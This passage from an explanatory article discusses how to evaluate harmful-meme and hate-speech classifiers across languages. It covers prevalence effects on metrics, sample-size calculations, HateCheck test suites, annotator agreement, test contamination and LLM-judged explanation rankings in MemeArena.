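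Macro-F1 falls from 0.87 to 0.53 with no change in the model, so two languages can have very different scores just because one dataset contains more harmful memes. The number of labels also affects the score. A model that separates harmful from acceptable memes perfectly but guesses between two equally common kinds of harm would score 1.0 on a dataset labelled only as harmful or acceptable, and 0.67 on one that splits harmful memes by kind. Ranking languages by macro-F1 on unrelated datasets therefore mostly compares the datasets. Recall and the false positive rate avoid the prevalence problem, but they are comparable only if "harmful" means the same thing in both datasets.

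HateDay deals with prevalence by randomly sampling 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Across models and places, average precision was 9.4% on these tweets, 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on hand-written test cases. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate performance in practice. That is right for a moderator who has to review the flagged tweets. But a random ranking has an average precision equal to the prevalence of hate, which is about 0.7% on HateDay and about 70% on the multilingual set of hand-written cases. Much of the drop therefore comes from hate being rare, so it doesn't measure how much harder real tweets are to judge.

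Random samples also include the acceptable posts that are hardest to distinguish from hate speech. In HateDay, offensive posts that are not hate speech outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. A test containing only hate speech and polite conversation would not measure whether a model can tell hateful posts from merely offensive ones.

HateDay covers only text from one platform on one day in September 2022, so it can't be used to test models on memes. It also contains few hateful posts, from 31 in the Kenyan sample to 430 in the Indian one.

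### How many harmful posts a test needs

The random posts from Bluesky show how uncertain a small test can be. Gemini caught 16 of the 24 harmful ones, a recall of 0.67. A 95% Wilson interval, which stays reliable with small counts, is

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With r = 16/24, n = 24 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.82, so Gemini might miss anywhere from 18% to 53% of harmful Bluesky posts. GPT-5.6 caught 14 of the 24 (0.39 to 0.76), so the test doesn't show which model has higher recall. Both models catch more than Bluesky's own system, which caught 3 of the 24 and whose interval (0.04 to 0.31) doesn't overlap with theirs.

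A test meant to detect a difference of ten points in recall needs far more harmful posts. If two groups of posts are independent, as when researchers compare one model's recall in two languages, the number of harmful posts required in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / d²

where d is the difference between the recall figures r₁ and r₂. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For recall of 0.70 and 0.60, n is about 350.

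Comparing two models on the same posts takes fewer posts, because only those on which the models disagree affect the result. If 15% of harmful posts are caught only by the first model and 5% only by the second, about 155 harmful posts are enough to detect the difference. Measuring the cultural part of a gap combines two such comparisons, one in each language. If the models disagree on 20% of harmful posts in each language, detecting a cultural part of ten points takes about 300 harmful posts per language. The six-language study's German test set seems to have contained 11 hateful memes, far fewer than that.

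Finding 350 harmful posts by random sampling can be a huge job:

| Source | Harmful share | Random posts to label |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 2.7% | 13,000 |
| French tweets | 0.60% | 58,000 |
| English tweets | 0.19% | 181,000 |
| Portuguese tweets | 0.11% | 328,000 |

The Twitter shares come from the later audit by Tonneau and colleagues, who found 181 hateful tweets among 30,000 in French but only 32 among 30,000 in Portuguese. With three annotators per tweet, the Portuguese test alone would need almost a million labels. The whole audit, probably the largest project of its kind, produced 1.6 million labels.

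### Searching for harmful posts and writing test cases

A cheaper approach uses two sets of posts. A random sample provides the false positive rate, and a few thousand posts are often enough for this. A targeted collection provides the harmful posts needed to measure recall.

Researchers often find likely hate by running a classifier and labelling its highest-scoring posts, but this can miss the posts that matter most. In HateDay, reviewing the top-scoring tenth of tweets would find 70% to 90% of the hate in most languages but only 40% in Turkish. The hateful tweets that the classifiers ranked too low were ambiguous more often than hateful tweets in general, and in most samples they included a disproportionate share of attacks related to politics and gender. A test built from the top-scoring posts would leave out many of the coded local insults that a general model is likely to miss.

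Local people can suggest search terms and communities that help researchers find harmful posts the classifier missed, and user reports can supply others. Researchers should also label a random sample of low-scoring posts. If they label one in fifty, each harmful post they find represents about fifty, so finding a few can substantially lower the estimated recall. The estimate will be uncertain, but it won't require assuming that the classifier found everything.

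Written test cases can cover situations that a collection lacks. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) contains 36,582 short test sentences in ten languages, written by native-speaking experts. Each sentence belongs to a specific test, such as threats, insults with altered spelling, or replies that condemn hate. Some tests exist in only one or two languages, such as a Mandarin test that replaces characters with others that sound the same.

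The team trained a classifier on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.85 on ordinary Spanish test data. Of the written Spanish cases that quoted hate to condemn it, the classifier correctly labelled only 40% as not hateful. In Arabic, which it had not been trained on for this task, the figure was 10%. An overall score would have hidden the classifier's tendency to flag people who were arguing against hate. The templates also allow direct comparisons between target groups. In French, macro-F1 was 0.71 on sentences about women and 0.56 on otherwise identical sentences about gay people.

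A model that passes these tests may still fail on something they don't cover, as Röttger and colleagues point out. The experts adapted the English cases to each language instead of translating them literally, which made the cases more realistic but means that scores in different languages are not strictly comparable. About 89% of the cases come from templates, so thousands of them differ by only a word or two and are not independent tests. The suite also contains no images.

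For culture-specific harm, the most important gap is in the choice of tests. The team started from an English suite and dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for slurs with a second, harmless meaning, because most of the other languages had no direct equivalents. Understanding such words depends heavily on local knowledge. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) shows what a suite carried over from English can miss. It adds six multilingual tests to 28 existing ones for Hindi, and every model tested did very poorly on the new tests.

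The same method could work for memes if local people chose the tests as well as the wording. For the nickname "late ferry", they could make four versions: the empty office chair with the nickname, the same chair with an open insult, a photograph of a real ferry running late, and a post objecting to the nickname. A model that catches only the open insult probably lacks the local reference. One that flags all four is reacting to the words regardless of how they are used.

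### How well people agree

Disagreement among annotators limits how high a model can score, but the limit is not simply the percentage of posts on which two annotators agree.

Researchers can't tell whether a score of 80% leaves much room for improvement unless they know how disagreement among annotators is spread over the memes. Suppose each annotator has an 85% chance of giving the community's majority answer on every meme. Two annotators then agree on about 75% of the memes, close to the rough figure for Americans in the five-country study. A model that always gave the community's majority answer would match the majority vote of five annotators on 97% of the memes. Suppose instead that the chance is 99% on half of the memes and 57% on the other half. Two annotators still agree on about 75%, but the same model would match the five-person vote on only 81%.

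A direct measurement needs a second panel. If ten people from the community label each post, researchers can split them at random into two panels of five and check how well one panel's majority vote predicts the other's. A model that predicts a panel's vote as well as the other panel does is as good as this test can show.

High agreement on a random sample can also be misleading. In HateDay, all three annotators chose the same label for 93.4% of the tweets, mainly because most tweets are obviously harmless. They agreed far less about hate: in one analysis of 423 hateful tweets from the later audit, all three had flagged only 103, and only one annotator had flagged another 169. The annotators settled such cases by discussion, or the study's first author reviewed them. The review kept the policy consistent across languages, but it also gave one person influence over labels in languages where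 the right label might depend on a local reference.

Agreement between human annotators also varies by language. In the audit, the chance-corrected agreement score ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. A model could recognise harmful content equally well in both languages and still score lower in Spanish because the Spanish labels are noisier. Each language therefore needs its own human score alongside the model's.

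### Test memes seen in training and references that age

Public test sets become less useful over time because developers collect training data from the web. A general model may have been trained on Hateful Memes, released in 2020, including its labels. Newer regional datasets have had less time to spread. If this raises the model's English recall by five points, the English gap looks five points too small and the formula overstates the cultural part by five points.

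Researchers can avoid this by collecting new memes and keeping them private, but new memes often contain references that appeared after the model's training ended. A lower score on the new memes could mean that the model had memorised the old test or that it doesn't know the latest references. Including both new memes with old references and new memes with recent ones would separate the two explanations. If recall drops on the memes with old references, memorisation probably inflated the old score. If it drops only on those with recent references, the model's knowledge is probably out of date.

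The dataset needs a date for each reference as well as for each post. Rules change too, so the labels should include the version of the policy that the annotators applied. Majumdar and colleagues suggest replacing static benchmarks with a continuing stream of new posts. Researchers would still need to keep part of the test fixed to tell whether a change in scores came from the model or from the posts.

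### Labels and judgements made by models

When a model writes the labels, as in the Singapore study, its mistakes can hide another model's misses and cause correct flags to be counted as errors. Suppose the labelling model mislabels 20 of 100 harmful memes as acceptable because they use a local code. A general model that misses the same 20 and catches the rest then has a measured recall of 100%, although its true recall is 80%. A locally trained model that catches all 100 has the same measured recall, but 20 of its correct flags are counted as false. Researchers can use models to find candidate posts, but people should assign the labels used for scoring.

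A harmful/acceptable label also doesn't show whether a model understood the post. *MemeArena* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure understanding by comparing models' explanations. For each harmful meme, GPT-4o invented three viewers: one whose background was closely related to the meme, one with a looser connection, and one who came across it by chance. Fifteen models explained the harm from each viewer's position. Four of the stronger models then merged the explanations into a shared guideline and used it to judge which of two explanations was better.

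The results became Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Gemini 2 came first with a rating of 1,448, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL came second with 1,308. The formula predicts that Gemini would win about 69% of comparisons between the two.

The shared guideline reduced judges' known tendency to favour their own answers. When each judge used its own explanation as the reference, Qwen ranked itself higher and Gemini lower than the full panel did. Qwen's agreement with the panel's ranking was 0.68, where 1 means identical rankings, and rose to 0.97 with the shared guideline.

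But this measures how closely each judge agrees with the joint vote of all four. If all four misunderstand a reference, they can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which arises because the judges look nothing up. All four judges were also being tested. A model invented the viewers, so real people with those backgrounds might not react as described.

MemeArena also can't show whether a model is too strict, because it uses only harmful memes. Its ratings are relative, so the top model could still explain many memes badly. Judging a meme from several viewpoints would be more useful with real viewers. Local annotators could explain what they see in each meme, and other people from the same community could compare those explanations with the models'. The set would also need harmless memes, because a model can write a persuasive account of harm that isn't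 there.
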